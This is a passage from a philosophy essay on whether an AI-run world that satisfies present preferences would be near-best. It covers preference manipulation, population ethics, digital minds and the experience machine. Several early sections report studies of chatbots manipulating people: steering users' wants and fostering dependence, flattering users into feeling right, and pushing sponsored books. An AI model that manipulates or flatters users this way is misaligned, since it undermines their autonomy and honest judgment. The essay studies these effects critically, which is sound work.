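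The best evidence of changed wants comes from *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), a study of AI companionship from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. The researchers adjusted a chatbot's internal workings to make it more or less eager to form a relationship with the user. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to different versions and had them chat for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

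At the first session, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had narrowed to 4 points. Yet at the end of the month, people who had used the relationship-seeking versions wanted future AI companionship about 6 points more, and they felt sadder when conversations ended. Their emotional and social health was no better. For every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking version rather than a colder one, about one more came to want the AI more while liking it less. Among another 1,506 people who had only one conversation, the type of chatbot made no difference to their interest in AI companionship a month later.

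Six points is a modest change, and it measures what people said they intended to do. Kirk and colleagues didn't follow people after the month ended, so the new want may have faded. But the chatbots had made people want more of what chatbots provide without bringing them lasting benefit, and researchers couldn't have seen that lack of benefit from ratings of single conversations.

Evidence from services in ordinary use is harder to interpret. *Directional AI Advice* (2026), a field experiment in healthcare, found that a chatbot's effect on patients' diagnostic tests seemed to persist at later visits, while its effect on prescriptions did not. Patients may have started asking their doctors for different things, but they may also have kept consulting other AI tools, and the result was only marginally significant.

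In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI to classify a much larger sample, 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's chatbot Claude during one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could give users false beliefs, replace users' value judgments with the AI's, or lead users to act against their values. Severe cases of each kind made up less than one in a thousand conversations. Moderate or severe cases were much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8%.

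These figures measure risk. Clear signs that users had actually adopted false beliefs appeared in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that they had acted against their values in 0.018%. Sharma and colleagues found no confirmed case of a distorted value judgment, but they could detect one only if the user recognised the problem in the same conversation. Someone whose wants have changed usually has nothing to complain about, so this method would tend to miss preference shifts.

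### Influence people are glad of

People learn what to like from parents, friends, teachers and advertisements, so they have no set of wants free of outside influence for an AI to preserve. An AI that never changed what anyone wanted would be a poor teacher and a dull companion. Carroll and colleagues point out that influence may be the main reason to use an AI system in education and therapy.

AI might also widen people's tastes. A service that covered every cuisine, sport and kind of music could introduce people to things they would love but had never heard of. Kirk and colleagues found a small example of an acquired taste, in which people came to like the colder chatbots more over the month after finding them less engaging at first. A service that went by first impressions would have switched these users to a friendlier chatbot.

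Good teachers raise their pupils' standards, which makes them harder to please, but a system that developers reward for satisfaction has an incentive to make its users easier to please. Advertising is a closer comparison, since advertisers also create wants that they can profitably satisfy. But advertisers compete and pull people in different directions, while a few AI services could have a more uniform effect. In the study of dilemmas, the chatbots of three rival companies shifted people's values in nearly the same direction, though Rahman and colleagues found no sign that people's values or advice became more alike.

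### Tests for legitimate influence

Knowing about an influence doesn't seem to protect people much, which is a problem for the proposal to allow influence as long as people know about it. When Salvi and colleagues labelled the sponsored books and warned people that the chatbot would promote some titles, 55.5% still chose a sponsored book, not significantly fewer than without the warning. A disclaimer didn't protect users of Naaman's biased writing assistant either. Disclosure still has some value, because people who know about the influence can avoid the service. But as a test of legitimacy it is also too strict, since friends pick up each other's tastes all the time without announcing it.

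People could instead judge the influence afterwards. Bob's conversion would pass this test, because the converted Bob is delighted with it. The experiments suggest that real people are also easily satisfied with what has influenced them. Salvi and colleagues let participants swap their book for a dollar, and about a third kept the book, whether or not a chatbot had pushed them towards it. Roughly six in seven of the keepers in the persuasion groups stood by their choice after learning which books were sponsored.

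Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those whose chatbot took their side came away more convinced they were right and less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated the chatbot more highly and were more willing to use it again. In the Claude conversations, Sharma and colleagues found that users gave above-average ratings to exchanges that risked distorting their beliefs or values. Most users who had adopted false beliefs kept them. Those who had sent messages the AI wrote for them were more likely to express regret, perhaps because they soon saw how the other person reacted.

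Testing whether a change is reversible avoids relying on what the changed person thinks. If the old wants return once the AI stops influencing the person, the person hasn't lost much. By this standard, most of the political persuasion that Hackenburg and colleagues measured did little damage. But people might use the same AI service all their lives, and then nobody would find out whether their old wants would return. Much of education also fails the test, since people who have learned to read can't go back to seeing a page as meaningless marks, though hardly anyone wishes they could.

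The person's earlier self could decide instead. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) recommends that these systems learn which changes users would welcome. A user might ask a service to help her enjoy vegetables and never to make her fonder of gambling. This seems the best of these tests for foreseeable changes, but Derek would have asked for help to become a poet. People also refuse changes that might be good for them, as most would refuse the eccentric billionaire's pill. And if people are asked after their wants have shifted, their answers will reflect the new wants.

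Carroll and colleagues propose a stricter rule. An AI may influence someone only if every version of that person it could bring about would prefer the result to having no AI at all. This rule protects Bob, but it also stops the AI from doing anything for him. In Maya's case the rule is too lax. It permits the change in her tastes because, both before and after the change, she would rather have two evenings of videos than no service. Yet at the start she valued music more than three times as much as the videos.

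Since these tests fail in different cases, a change that passes most of them is probably fine. Suppose a woman asks an AI to help her enjoy the outdoors, knows how it is encouraging her, and still goes hiking after a year without it. We have little reason to object, even though the AI changed what she wants. Bob's conversion does worse on these tests. He would approve of it afterwards, and his old preferences would return if the AI left him alone, but he would have refused it beforehand and the stricter rule forbids it.

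### What a perfect satisfaction score would mean

Suppose the AI systems in the satisfied world report that they are meeting every want that doesn't conflict with someone else's. They might have done this by serving people's wants or by changing them, and asking people whether they are satisfied can't show which. Telling the difference would require records of what people wanted earlier, and it would help to compare people who use different AI systems, or none.

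The way people's wants had changed could also give a clue. Steering is most useful when the original want is hard to satisfy. If people had mostly lost interest in things that stay hard to provide, such as other people's time, the AI systems would be a likely cause. If their wants had moved towards things that are hard to provide as often as towards easy ones, steering would be a less likely explanation. The same check applies to a few people's wish to fill the unused galaxies with happy lives, which would take vast resources. If that wish had disappeared, it would matter a great deal whether people had thought about it and lost interest or AI had talked them out of it.

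Someone who agrees with Heathwood that satisfying a desire benefits a person no matter who created the desire might not object to the steering. But the optimist treats people's contentment as a sign that little is missing, and it is a much weaker sign if the systems that serve people also taught them what to want. Maya would say under either plan that she had everything she wanted, and only someone who had asked her before the first evening would know that she used to want to play music.

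## Decide whether creating new flourishing beings counts

The satisfied world gives ten billion people what they want, but its unused stars could support many more people who would be just as glad to be alive. Whether their absence counts against the satisfied world is a question in population ethics, the branch of moral philosophy that compares outcomes with different people or different numbers of people. If their absence counts, the satisfied world's score could fall from 1 to almost 0.

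### Four ways to count

Suppose a larger world contains the same ten billion people and enough others to make ten trillion. Suppose also that everyone in both worlds gets everything they want, that each person's satisfied wants add up to 50, and that the extra people don't make the original ten billion worse off.

| What counts | Satisfied world | Larger world |
|---|---|---|
| The wants of people alive now | 500 billion | 500 billion |
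| The wants of everyone who will ever exist | 500 billion | 500 billion or 500 trillion, depending on which world comes about |
| Every satisfied want, as an addition to the total | 500 billion | 500 trillion |
| Only unmet wants, as debts | 0 | 0 |

If only the wants of people alive now count, the two worlds are equally good, except where present people's wishes about the future, such as for grandchildren, favor one of them. This rule has the ugly implication that if present people buried waste that will poison a city in 300 years, the poisoning would count as a loss only if they minded.

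Counting everyone who will ever exist, rather than only those alive now, makes the comparison depend on what people decide to do. If the satisfied world comes about, the extra people never exist and the worlds tie. If the larger world comes about, the extra people count, and the larger world is far better because they would have got nothing they wanted in the satisfied world. The rule also gives absurd results for miserable people. If humanity decides not to create a million people who would suffer constantly, their suffering doesn't count because they never exist, so the rule implies that creating them would have been no worse.

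Moral actualism is the view that only actual people matter. *Modal Ethics* (2018) rejects it on the grounds that people who might exist matter in at least one way. If we do create them, we shouldn't leave them badly off when we could make them better off without making anyone else much worse off. Someone can accept this without thinking that creating them makes the world better.

On the total view, creating new flourishing beings makes the world better. If wellbeing consists of satisfied wants, the satisfied world has a thousandth of the value of the larger one, and a far smaller fraction of the value humanity could achieve by using every star within reach. The optimist therefore needs a reason to think that satisfying a new person's wants adds nothing.

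### Satisfied wants as paid debts

In *A Pareto Principle for Possible People*, the philosopher Christoph Fehige (1998) argues that a satisfied preference is exactly as good as no preference at all, a view he calls anti-frustrationism. He sums it up as "We don't do any good by creating satisfied extra preferences" (quoted in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Antifrustrationism*). Peter Singer suggested a similar moral ledger, in which creating an unsatisfied preference enters a debit and satisfying it only cancels the debit.

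*Making desires satisfied, making satisfied desires* (Dietz 2023) repeats an example of Fehige's that makes anti-frustrationism attractive. Someone paints the tree nearest the Sydney Opera House red, then gives Kate a pill that makes her wish for that tree to be red. It is hard to believe that this does Kate a favour. Anti-frustrationism also handles Parfit's addict well. If satisfying the craving only cancels it, only the regret counts, and the forty years total −29,200 instead of a gain of 116,800.

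If everyone in the satisfied world really has everything they want, that world scores 0, the highest possible score. This seems to prove the optimist right, but a world in which nobody ever lived also scores 0.

The tie breaks in favour of the empty world if anyone wants something they can't have. The satisfied world leaves conflicting wants unmet, so some people in it still want the best garden in the street or want everyone to share their faith. If each person has one such want with a strength of 1, the satisfied world scores −10 billion and the larger world −10 trillion. By this standard, the larger world is a thousand times worse, and the best world has no people.

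Gustaf Arrhenius also objected that, for individual lives, the view implies that a fully satisfied life of one year would be as good as a fully satisfied life of a hundred. Both would be better than a hundred-year life with a single unmet want. Dietz calls the view radically pessimistic and expects many people to hesitate to accept it, though Fehige accepts it.

Anti-frustrationism also implies that losing a preference is as good as satisfying it. A fox that decides the grapes are sour, and so stops wanting them, does as well as a fox that eats them. On this view, it would be a pure improvement if an AI service talked the devout out of their hopes and the gardeners out of their ambitions.

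Dietz looks for a more moderate way to deny that creating and then satisfying a want benefits someone. Suppose a hypnotist makes a woman want a copy of *The Song of Roland*. Even if the hypnosis did her no good, giving her the book surely benefits her, because she now wants it. A bystander who knows that the hypnosis will happen and can't prevent it also benefits her by ordering the book in advance. A satisfactory theory has to count the want when other people satisfy it, without implying that the hypnotist benefited her by creating it.

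Under the best rule Dietz finds, we ignore a want only when judging from the position of someone deciding whether to create it. But then there is no single fact about how well the woman's life goes. It could go well from the bystander's position and badly from the hypnotist's, and the hypnotist could look back a week later and correctly count the book as a benefit. Dietz regards these as serious drawbacks. An AI service that shaped the wants of ten billion people would be in the hypnotist's position every day.

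### Does the wish to go on living help?

Most people want to stay alive, so anti-frustrationists can say that the satisfied world is better than a world emptied by extinction. The Center for Reducing Suffering notes that such views can treat premature death as bad when it frustrates preferences or ruins life projects. If ten billion people each want to keep living with a strength of 100, killing them all leaves a debt of a trillion. On the gamble scale, a satisfied world with no other debts would score exactly 1.

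But this applies only to people who have that wish. Dietz mentions a newborn baby, a carefree teenager and a heartbroken lover, who may have no strong desires about their distant future. Most of us think each of them would lose a great deal by dying. If satisfying a want adds no value, death would be bad for them only because it frustrated wants they already have.

The wish to live also gives no reason to have another generation. Suppose people stop having children and live out their lives in comfort. Many would be disappointed, because they want humanity to continue. If this disappointment has a strength of 1 for each of ten billion people, it totals 10 billion. But humanity can't last forever, so some later generation will have to be the last and will presumably be just as disappointed. Meanwhile, every generation adds unmet wants of its own. If those come to 100 million per generation,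 total dissatisfaction is 10 billion if humanity stops now and 110 billion if it stops after a thousand more generations.

With these numbers, continuing is better only if, within a hundred generations (about 3,000 years), humanity reaches a generation that is content to be the last. Anti-frustrationists can therefore explain why nobody should kill the inhabitants of the satisfied world, but they have trouble explaining why those inhabitants should have grandchildren.

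### Neutrality about new lives

People who find this too bleak may still feel that nobody misses out by never existing. The philosopher Jan Narveson wrote that we favour "making people happy" but are "neutral about making happy people." John Broome named the second half the intuition of neutrality. It fits how most people think about having children. A couple who could have a happy child and decide not to haven't wronged anyone, and few of us would say they made the world worse. Some philosophers defend neutrality on the principle that one outcome can be better than another only if it is better for someone. A person who never exists isn't worse off than they would have been.

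Neutrality about creating people seems wrong for miserable lives, since a couple who know their child would suffer terribly have a strong reason not to have it. The view that creating an unhappy person is bad but creating a happy one is neutral is called the procreation asymmetry.

Johann Frick explains the asymmetry by comparing people with promises. We have a reason to keep the promises we make, but no reason to make extra promises just to keep them. Similarly, we have a reason to make people's lives go well if they exist, but no reason to create people so that their lives can go well. *Against Conditional Beneficence* objects that this makes our concern for people purely negative. The aim "if this person exists, their life goes well" is logically equivalent to "this person doesn't exist with a life that goes badly". An empty world achieves that aim perfectly, so Frick's explanation leads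 back towards Fehige's conclusion.

Broome's main objection is that adding a person can't be neutral at more than one level of wellbeing if "neutral" means "equally good". Suppose that adding Ada to the world is neutral whether her wellbeing is 20 or 50. Both worlds are then exactly as good as the world without her, and therefore as good as each other. But the world where her wellbeing is 50 is better, because she is better off and nobody else is affected.

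A defender can reply that neutral means "neither better nor worse" without meaning "equal". This removes the contradiction but creates what Broome calls greedy neutrality, in which neutral additions swallow up real losses. Consider three worlds:

| | The original ten billion | Ten billion newcomers |
|---|---|---|
| World A | 50 each | none |
| World B | 50 each | 20 each |
| World C | 49 each | 50 each |

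World C is better than World B, because the newcomers gain 30 each and the others lose only 1. If World C were worse than World A, World B would also be worse than World A. But World B only adds people with decent lives to World A, which is supposed to be neutral. So World C isn't worse than World A, even though everyone in World A is worse off in World C. Neutrality therefore doesn't protect the inhabitants of the satisfied world from sacrifices for newcomers.

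On this reply, the satisfied world also has no single score, because it can't be ranked against a future with trillions of happy people. The optimist can still say that nothing clearly beats it, but this is a weaker claim than saying that it achieves nine-tenths of the best.

*The intuition of neutrality and consequentialist thinking* sets out a version of neutrality that always permits not creating new people if their existence wouldn't benefit those who will exist anyway. It forbids creating new people if the only outcome that is best for those who will exist anyway doesn't include them. Parents would therefore do wrong by having a happy child if this left the people already alive even slightly worse off overall. In a world of great abundance, the rule would rarely forbid creating people, because doing so would take so little from everyone else.

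The asymmetry has its own difficulty with large populations. If one life in a million is bad, the satisfied world contains 10,000 bad lives and the larger world contains ten million. Since the happy newcomers count for nothing, the larger world is worse, and some philosophers have argued that the asymmetry favours extinction. Frick and others dispute this. A milder asymmetry, which counts good lives but gives bad ones more weight, avoids the problem. MacAskill, allowing for moral uncertainty, gives bads such as suffering around four to ten times as much weight as goods. Even at ten times, ten million bad lives would cancel out only 100 million good ones, a hundred-thousandth of the larger world's population.

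No repair will satisfy everyone, because Arrhenius has proved that no ranking of populations can meet every condition on certain short lists, though each condition seems hard to deny.

### What people say about new lives

Most people in surveys don't find neutrality obvious, though much of its support comes from seeming obvious. In an experiment by the economist Dean Spears, participants read about a couple deciding whether to have another child. Nearly 75% thought it relevant both that the child might have a life full of happiness and that it might have a life full of suffering. Only 15% thought the suffering mattered and the happiness didn't.

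*Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) reports Spears's result and adds nine experiments, with 5,776 participants in all. In one, 157 Americans imagined a million people whose lives were neither happy nor unhappy, then rated the effect of adding one more person, from 1 (much worse) to 7 (much better). Adding an extremely happy person scored 5.06 on average and adding an extremely unhappy one scored 3.08. These are about equally far from the midpoint of 4, so there was no sign of the asymmetry. Adding a person with a neutral life scored 4.23, slightly above the midpoint.

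The size of the existing population made a difference. Among another 369 people, adding one happy person scored 5.64 when the world was empty and 4.74 when it already held ten billion people.

Another experiment is closer to the choice between the satisfied world and the larger one. Participants compared two civilisations in which everyone was equally happy, one with ten times as many people as the other. On a scale where 4 again meant no preference, they favoured 10,000 people over 1,000 (average 5.12) and ten million over one million (4.33), but slightly favoured one billion over ten billion (3.71). The median participant thought the ideal size for a happy civilisation was 1.5 million people.

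At face value, this supports the optimist. New happy lives would matter a lot when there are few people and hardly at all once there are billions, so ten billion would be enough. But several participants mentioned overcrowding, although the instructions had ruled it out. People are also bad at responding to large numbers. In one study, people were willing to pay about as much to help 2,000 birds as to help 200,000.

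People's answers moved towards the total view when Caviola and colleagues asked them to think hard. Participants compared 1,000 people at the highest possible level of happiness, 100, with a billion people at 50, who have 500,000 times as much happiness in total. People who answered quickly favoured the smaller population, with an average answer of 2.91, while people who reflected favoured it only slightly, with an average of 3.55.

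Participants showed much more concern about suffering in their answers to other questions. They thought that about 62% of a population would have to be happy for its existence to be a good thing, even when the happiness and unhappiness were equally intense. *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes*, from the Center for Reducing Suffering, points out that when a pilot study asked about pushing a button to create a new world, the answers implied a required ratio of about 100 happy people to each unhappy one. People may be happy to add one more person to an imaginary world but much warier of creating a whole population.

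Reinstein, summarising two reviews that The Unjournal commissioned, found no later study that directly follows up these experiments. One reviewer, Stijn Bruers, has only weak confidence that people reject neutrality, because their answers may change with the options they are given. He also suspects that people answer cautiously when asked how many happy people would make a world "overall positive", and that asking what would make it "overall negative" might produce the opposite result. The other reviewer objects that an average of people's conflicting moral views may not match anyone's actual view. The answers did vary widely, with a standard deviation of 2 points on a seven-point scale for the comparison of one billion with ten billion.

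*Concrete Over Abstract* (Schoenegger and Grodeck, 2022) reports a related experiment in which people whose principles about population clashed with their judgements about particular cases tended to keep the judgement and drop the principle. Philosophers' general arguments for neutrality or the total view may therefore influence what people want less than a vivid example would.

### Minds that are easy to please

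If satisfied wants do add value, the total view creates a different problem for anyone who hopes for a flourishing future. The ten billion people in the satisfied world have a total value of 500 billion. Ten trillion people whose satisfied wants add up to only 0.05 each have the same total, and with one more such person, the total view ranks their world as better. This is an instance of Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion. In *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life*, he imagines people in such a world who never suffer, but "all they have is muzak and potatoes."

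Digital minds would make creating new flourishing beings practical. Forethought's *The Saturation View* notes that a future civilisation could search for the mind designs that produce the most wellbeing per unit of resources, then copy them in enormous numbers. If wellbeing consists of satisfied wants, the best design might be a mind with very modest but very strong desires.

Suppose engineers build a mind whose only want, with a strength of 50, is for a certain light to stay on. It runs on one watt, whereas a human body uses about 100. The power that sustains ten billion human bodies would run a trillion of these minds, with a total of 50 trillion, a hundred times as much as the satisfied world has. If the engineers could raise the strength of the want to 5,000, the total would be 10,000 times as much. The total would also rise whenever a human being gave up their share of energy, because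 that share could run a hundred more minds, so the minds wouldn't need to stay in unused parts of the universe.

Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom use the term "super-beneficiaries" for beings that gain far more from resources than humans do. Shulman and Bostrom think that ignoring these beings' interests could be a moral catastrophe, and that naively giving in to their claims could be a disaster for humanity. A super-beneficiary could be a digital mind that thinks much faster than we do or enjoys pleasures beyond our range, and it would be harder to dismiss than a mind that cares only about a light.

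There are several ways to discount the light-watchers. A number in a program may not correspond to how much a mind cares, and doubling it may change nothing that matters. Heathwood's requirement of genuine attraction would exclude a mind that merely acts to keep its light on, but not one that loved its light. On views that value variety among lives, the trillionth copy would add much less than the first. Hemmerich (2023), in *Trivially Satisfied Desires*, argues that desires like the light-watchers' are a problem for desire-based theories of wellbeing in general, so the trouble doesn't come only from adding up wellbeing across populations.

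Neutrality and anti-frustrationism avoid the problem, because on both views creating the light-watchers does no good. But on both views, creating people who compose symphonies or raise children does no good either. Someone might think that creating a musician makes the world better, while creating a light-watcher barely does. Both have all their wants satisfied, so that person would have to explain the difference by what each of them wants or by what else their lives contain.

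### Willing servants

The satisfied world might contain many easily pleased minds even if nobody made them in order to create value. People want cheap labour and pleasant company, and the most convenient digital worker would want only to serve. In Douglas Adams's novel *The Restaurant at the End of the Universe*, diners meet an animal bred to want to be eaten, which cheerfully recommends parts of its own body. Most readers find this worse than eating an ordinary steak, or at least more disturbing, though the animal gets exactly what it wants.

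None of the four ways of counting gives a reason to object to creating the servants. Their wants are satisfied, so they make the world better on the total view and leave no unsatisfied wants to count against them in the ledger. A defender can add that the servants are glad to exist and would not exist in any other form.

Dietz quotes a remark by Connie Rosati that seems to capture what is wrong with creating a servant mind, though the remark is about a different case. Rosati says that when someone comes to care about new things through hypnosis or indoctrination, those things don't suit her, and "she has been made to fit them." But hypnosis overrides the wants a person already has, and a servant mind never had any others for its makers to override.

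A better objection is that if the makers could have given the same mind friendships, interests and the ability to refuse, with little sacrifice, then by the principle in *Modal Ethics* they have treated it badly. The defender can reply that a mind with such different wants would be a different mind, so this one has lost nothing. It is unclear how much makers could change a digital mind before it became another one. But the reply looks weak if they could add a love of music to a finished servant by updating it, because the servant already exists and could benefit.

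Makers who profit from contented servants have a reason to produce minds that report contentment whether or not they feel it, because the report costs less to engineer than the feeling. If anti-frustrationists or believers in the asymmetry are right, mistaking such reports for real contentment would be especially serious, because no number of happy servants could make up for the unhappy ones.

Present people may misjudge what is at stake. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) asked experts how accurately the public would estimate digital minds' total capacity for benefit and harm ten years after the first one is created. On a scale from 1 (strongly underestimates) to 7 (strongly overestimates), the median answer was 2. If the experts are right, a world that satisfied present preferences would give these minds much less consideration than they deserve.

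A world that satisfied everyone's present preferences might not contain any digital minds. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis and Ladak, 2024) reports nationally representative surveys of Americans from 2021 and 2023. In 2023, 38% supported legal rights for sentient AI, and 69% supported banning it. Some people presumably held both views, wanting no such minds to be built but wanting any that exist to be protected. A ban would prevent miserable servants and light-watchers, but also every digital life that might have gone as well as a human one. It would also frustrate anyone who wanted a digital child or companion, and the description of the satisfied world doesn't specify whose preference would prevail.

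## Look for goods that present people do not want

Even if we leave aside people who might never exist, the ten billion people in the satisfied world could be missing the best things in life, because nobody has thought of them or they sound too strange to try. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill worry that a fairly liberal society might even ban the most valuable goods for seeming unnatural or threatening the social order, much as nearly every country now bans most recreational drugs. The satisfied world leaves out wants that conflict with someone else's, but a wish to ban something nobody yet wants doesn't conflict with anyone's, so the satisfied world could include the ban.

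### Asking people who know both

In *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill suggested judging which of two pleasures is better by asking people who know both. If nearly all of them prefer one, and would do so even without feeling morally obliged to, that one is better. If they wouldn't give it up for any amount of the other, it is a pleasure of higher quality.

Mill knew that many people who love poetry when young later settle for easier pleasures. He thought a taste for finer pleasures dies easily when people have no time or opportunity to indulge it. If he was right, the satisfied world should keep such tastes alive, because everyone there has plenty of time. But somebody still has to ask people who have experienced both kinds of pleasure which they prefer and pass on their answers, and someone who has never read a novel may not want to hear from people who have.

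The test can't rank a good that nobody has tried. In the year 500, nobody could have compared a symphony with a folk song, and a panel who knew every pleasure then available would have had no sign that anything was missing. AI could help by inventing new experiences and offering them to volunteers, who could then compare them with ordinary life. But some goods might require a mind with senses that people lack or a far larger memory. Someone who changed enough to appreciate them might no longer remember what human friendship feels like, so there may never be a competent judge of the goods least like ours.

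### The experience machine

People have to imagine what they can't try, and their attachment to the life they already have may affect what they decide. In the best-known example, from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give you any experiences you liked for the rest of your life. You would float in a tank while seeming to write a great novel or make a friend, and you wouldn't know that none of it was real.

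Nozick thought we have good reasons to refuse. We want to do things, not just feel as if we are doing them. We also want to be a certain kind of person. *Happiness, Psychology, and Degrees of Realism* quotes his remark that someone in the tank is "an indeterminate blob", with no fact about whether they are brave or kind.

Many philosophers have used the experience machine as an argument against hedonism, since hedonists think that only experiences matter. If hedonism is true, people who refuse the machine are turning down the best life available to them, and a world that satisfies their present preferences would let them refuse. If they are right to refuse, their present preferences already take account of goods that a life of pleasure would lack.

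A simpler explanation for the refusals may be that people dislike abandoning the life they have known, whether it is real or virtual. De Brigard (2010) reached this conclusion in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, which asked participants to imagine learning that their whole life so far had taken place in a machine, and then to choose whether to leave it. Some read that in reality they were in a maximum-security prison, some that they were multimillionaire artists in Monaco, and others read nothing about their real lives. The artist's life attracted people about as much as a reality they knew nothing about. Only about 24 students read each version, so the comparison is rough.

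Weijers (2014), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, tried to remove such influences from Nozick's scenario. Cutting irrelevant details made people 16 percentage points more favourable to the machine. Asking what a stranger should do added 12 points, and making neither option the stranger's familiar life added another 12, for a total of 40.

The philosopher Basil Smith replied that people may have good reason to hold on to particular people and places. Weijers (2019), in *There's No Place Like Home*, tested part of this idea. In the first version, 140 Americans considered a machine that offered a far more enjoyable and varied life of normal length, including time with simulated versions of the people they loved. Asked to ignore the effects on others and say what would be best for themselves, 42% favoured accepting. Among another 101 people, who read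 the same description but were told that all their family and friends had already entered machines of their own, 68% favoured accepting.

So a real life without the people one loves appealed to only about a third of participants. Weijers infers that relationships matter to people more than reality does. Another possible reason is our reluctance to give up responsibility for loved ones, which *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* lists among the suspected influences on such answers. Participants might have still felt responsible in the first version, even though they were told to ignore it, while in the second version they had nobody left to abandon.

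Some philosophers object that experts judge thought experiments better than members of the public do. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* treats this as one of the main objections to the new research. But philosophers haven't lived in an experience machine either, so they don't qualify as Mill's competent judges any more than the public does.

These experiments show how easily people's answers change, though not that life in the machine is better. Learning that family and friends had already entered machines shifted answers by 26 points. Removing irrelevant details, asking about a stranger and making neither life the familiar one shifted them by 40 in total. A refusal is therefore weak evidence that an unfamiliar life would be worse. But if people mostly fear losing their friends, they might welcome a new good they could enjoy together, and meeting their present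 preferences might then get them much of the way to it.

### How much better the best things could be

If the best goods are only 10% better than familiar ones, a world that satisfies everyone's present preferences loses little by missing them. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the gap is enormous, because they expect value per unit of resources to follow a fat-tailed distribution. Wealth, city sizes and citations of scientific papers follow this pattern, as does the amount of good that different global health programmes do for the same money.

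These comparisons are suggestive, but human height doesn't follow the pattern, so we need a reason to think that value is more like wealth. Wealth is fat-tailed partly because money earns more money, and pleasure doesn't obviously work that way.

Moorhouse and MacAskill's second argument needs only uncertainty about how good the best use of resources is. If you are 90% sure that it is twice as good as familiar uses, and think there is a 10% chance that it is a thousand times as good, then its expected value is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 101.8 times that of familiar uses. On a linear view, a guaranteed familiar use would then be worth about as much as a 1% chance of the best use and a 99% chance of nothing. But you would still think it 90% likely that familiar uses are half as good as the best. So the argument shows that a great deal may be at stake, but not that familiar goods probably fall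 far short.

Gómez-Emilsson and Percy (2023) provide direct evidence about how much experiences differ in *The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis*. They hypothesize that the most intense pleasures and pains people can feel are at least a hundred times as intense as the mildest. They recruited participants online and, after removing likely bots and careless answers, had 97 adults. These participants described their most intense pleasures and pains, rated them from 0 to 10, and said how many times as intense the strongest was as the second strongest.

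The median answer was two for both pleasure and pain. If each step down to milder experiences were also a factor of two, six or seven steps would cover a hundredfold range. In simulations, a fat-tailed distribution of experiences matched the answers better than a normal distribution.

Participants' median rating was 9.6 for their strongest pleasure and 8.5 for their second strongest, which would make the first only about 13% more intense. But among those whose answers were consistent enough to compare, 88% gave a larger ratio between the two than their ratings implied. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy suspect that people squeeze a wide range of intensities into the top of the scale. If an experience rated 10 is ten times as intense as one rated 9, people whose best moments are a 9 get a tenth of the possible intensity, though they appear to get nine-tenths. For the same reason, surveys could make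 the satisfied world look nearly perfect.

The survey is a small pilot, and many people struggled with its questions. About one in six of those who gave usable ratios rated their second most intense experience above their most intense one. Participants may also have used "twice as intense" as a figure of speech. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy acknowledge the risk of exaggeration and recommend a larger study with questions to detect it. The hundredfold range depends on guessing the size of the lower steps, because participants compared only their strongest experiences.

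The larger problem is that the survey covers only experiences people have already had. If the most intense one is falling in love, people already want it, and in the satisfied world they will get help to have it where possible. A fat tail counts against the satisfied world only if people don't want the best experiences, or don't want them enough. The survey also didn't measure the resources needed to produce each experience, so we can't use it to estimate how much value a unit of resources could yield.

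### The Saturation View

Fat tails also create a problem. If one experience is far better than all the others, the best future on a linear view contains as many copies of that experience as possible. In Forethought's *The Saturation View* (April 2026), MacAskill calls this the monoculture problem and shows how it follows from two principles that most theories accept. He starts with a world of many different people who all have excellent lives. Raising everyone's wellbeing to the level of the happiest person improves this world, because nobody loses. Replacing everyone with copies of that person then leaves the number of people and their wellbeing unchanged, so most theories count the new world as equally good. The world of copies is therefore better than the original, varied world.

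MacAskill finds this hard to accept. He points out that few of us would choose to spend an extraordinarily long life reliving one perfect experience, even if it never bored us. Michelangelo's *David* also seems to matter more than its thousandth replica. He concludes that variety is valuable for its own sake.

In his theory, all possible kinds of good experience lie on a map, with similar kinds close together. Each good experience lights up its own place on the map and the places nearby. The brightness of each place has an upper limit, so further copies of an experience add less and less. Bad experiences have a matching darkness, and the value of a world is its total brightness minus its total darkness.

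MacAskill illustrates this with a three-by-three grid. The eight outer cells stand for kinds of experience that can be very good, and the centre stands for barely pleasant ones. An experience in an outer cell spreads its light equally over that cell and every cell touching it, including diagonally. A barely pleasant experience lights only the centre. A cell that receives x units of light has a brightness of x/(x + 1), and the grid's value is the sum of the nine brightnesses, so it is at most 9.

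We can use the grid to score worlds that contain only certain kinds of experience, in unlimited amounts:

| Kinds of experience | Cells lit | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Barely pleasant ones only | 1 | 0.11 |
| One corner cell | 4 | 0.44 |
| The middle cell of the top row | 6 | 0.67 |
| All three cells of the top row | 6 | 0.67 |
| The top row and the left cell of the middle row | 8 | 0.89 |
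| The middle cells of the top and bottom rows | 9 | 1.00 |

Suppose present people want only the three kinds of good in the top row. Even a world that fully meets those wants can score at most 0.67, which is mostly great but not near-best. Adding a fourth kind next to them raises the score to 0.89, just below the threshold of 0.9. But two kinds on opposite sides of the grid light all of it. How different the kinds are matters more than how many there are, and familiar human goods may lie close together because they all suit the same sort of mind.

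In the full theory, each experience lights only a tiny part of a vast map, so familiar goods could score much lower. On a grid of 100 by 100 cells, a block of 10 by 10 familiar kinds away from the edges would light 12 by 12 cells, or 144 out of 10,000, for a score of at most about 0.014.

Population size also matters. MacAskill prefers a version in which brightness grows almost in proportion to the number of copies until that number is enormous. In his example, it takes trillions of trillions of trillions of copies to get halfway to the limit, so ten billion copies would reach only about 10⁻²⁶ of the limit for their kind. At that scale the theory behaves almost like the total view, and the satisfied world scores extremely low mainly because its population is small.

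### Objections to the Saturation View

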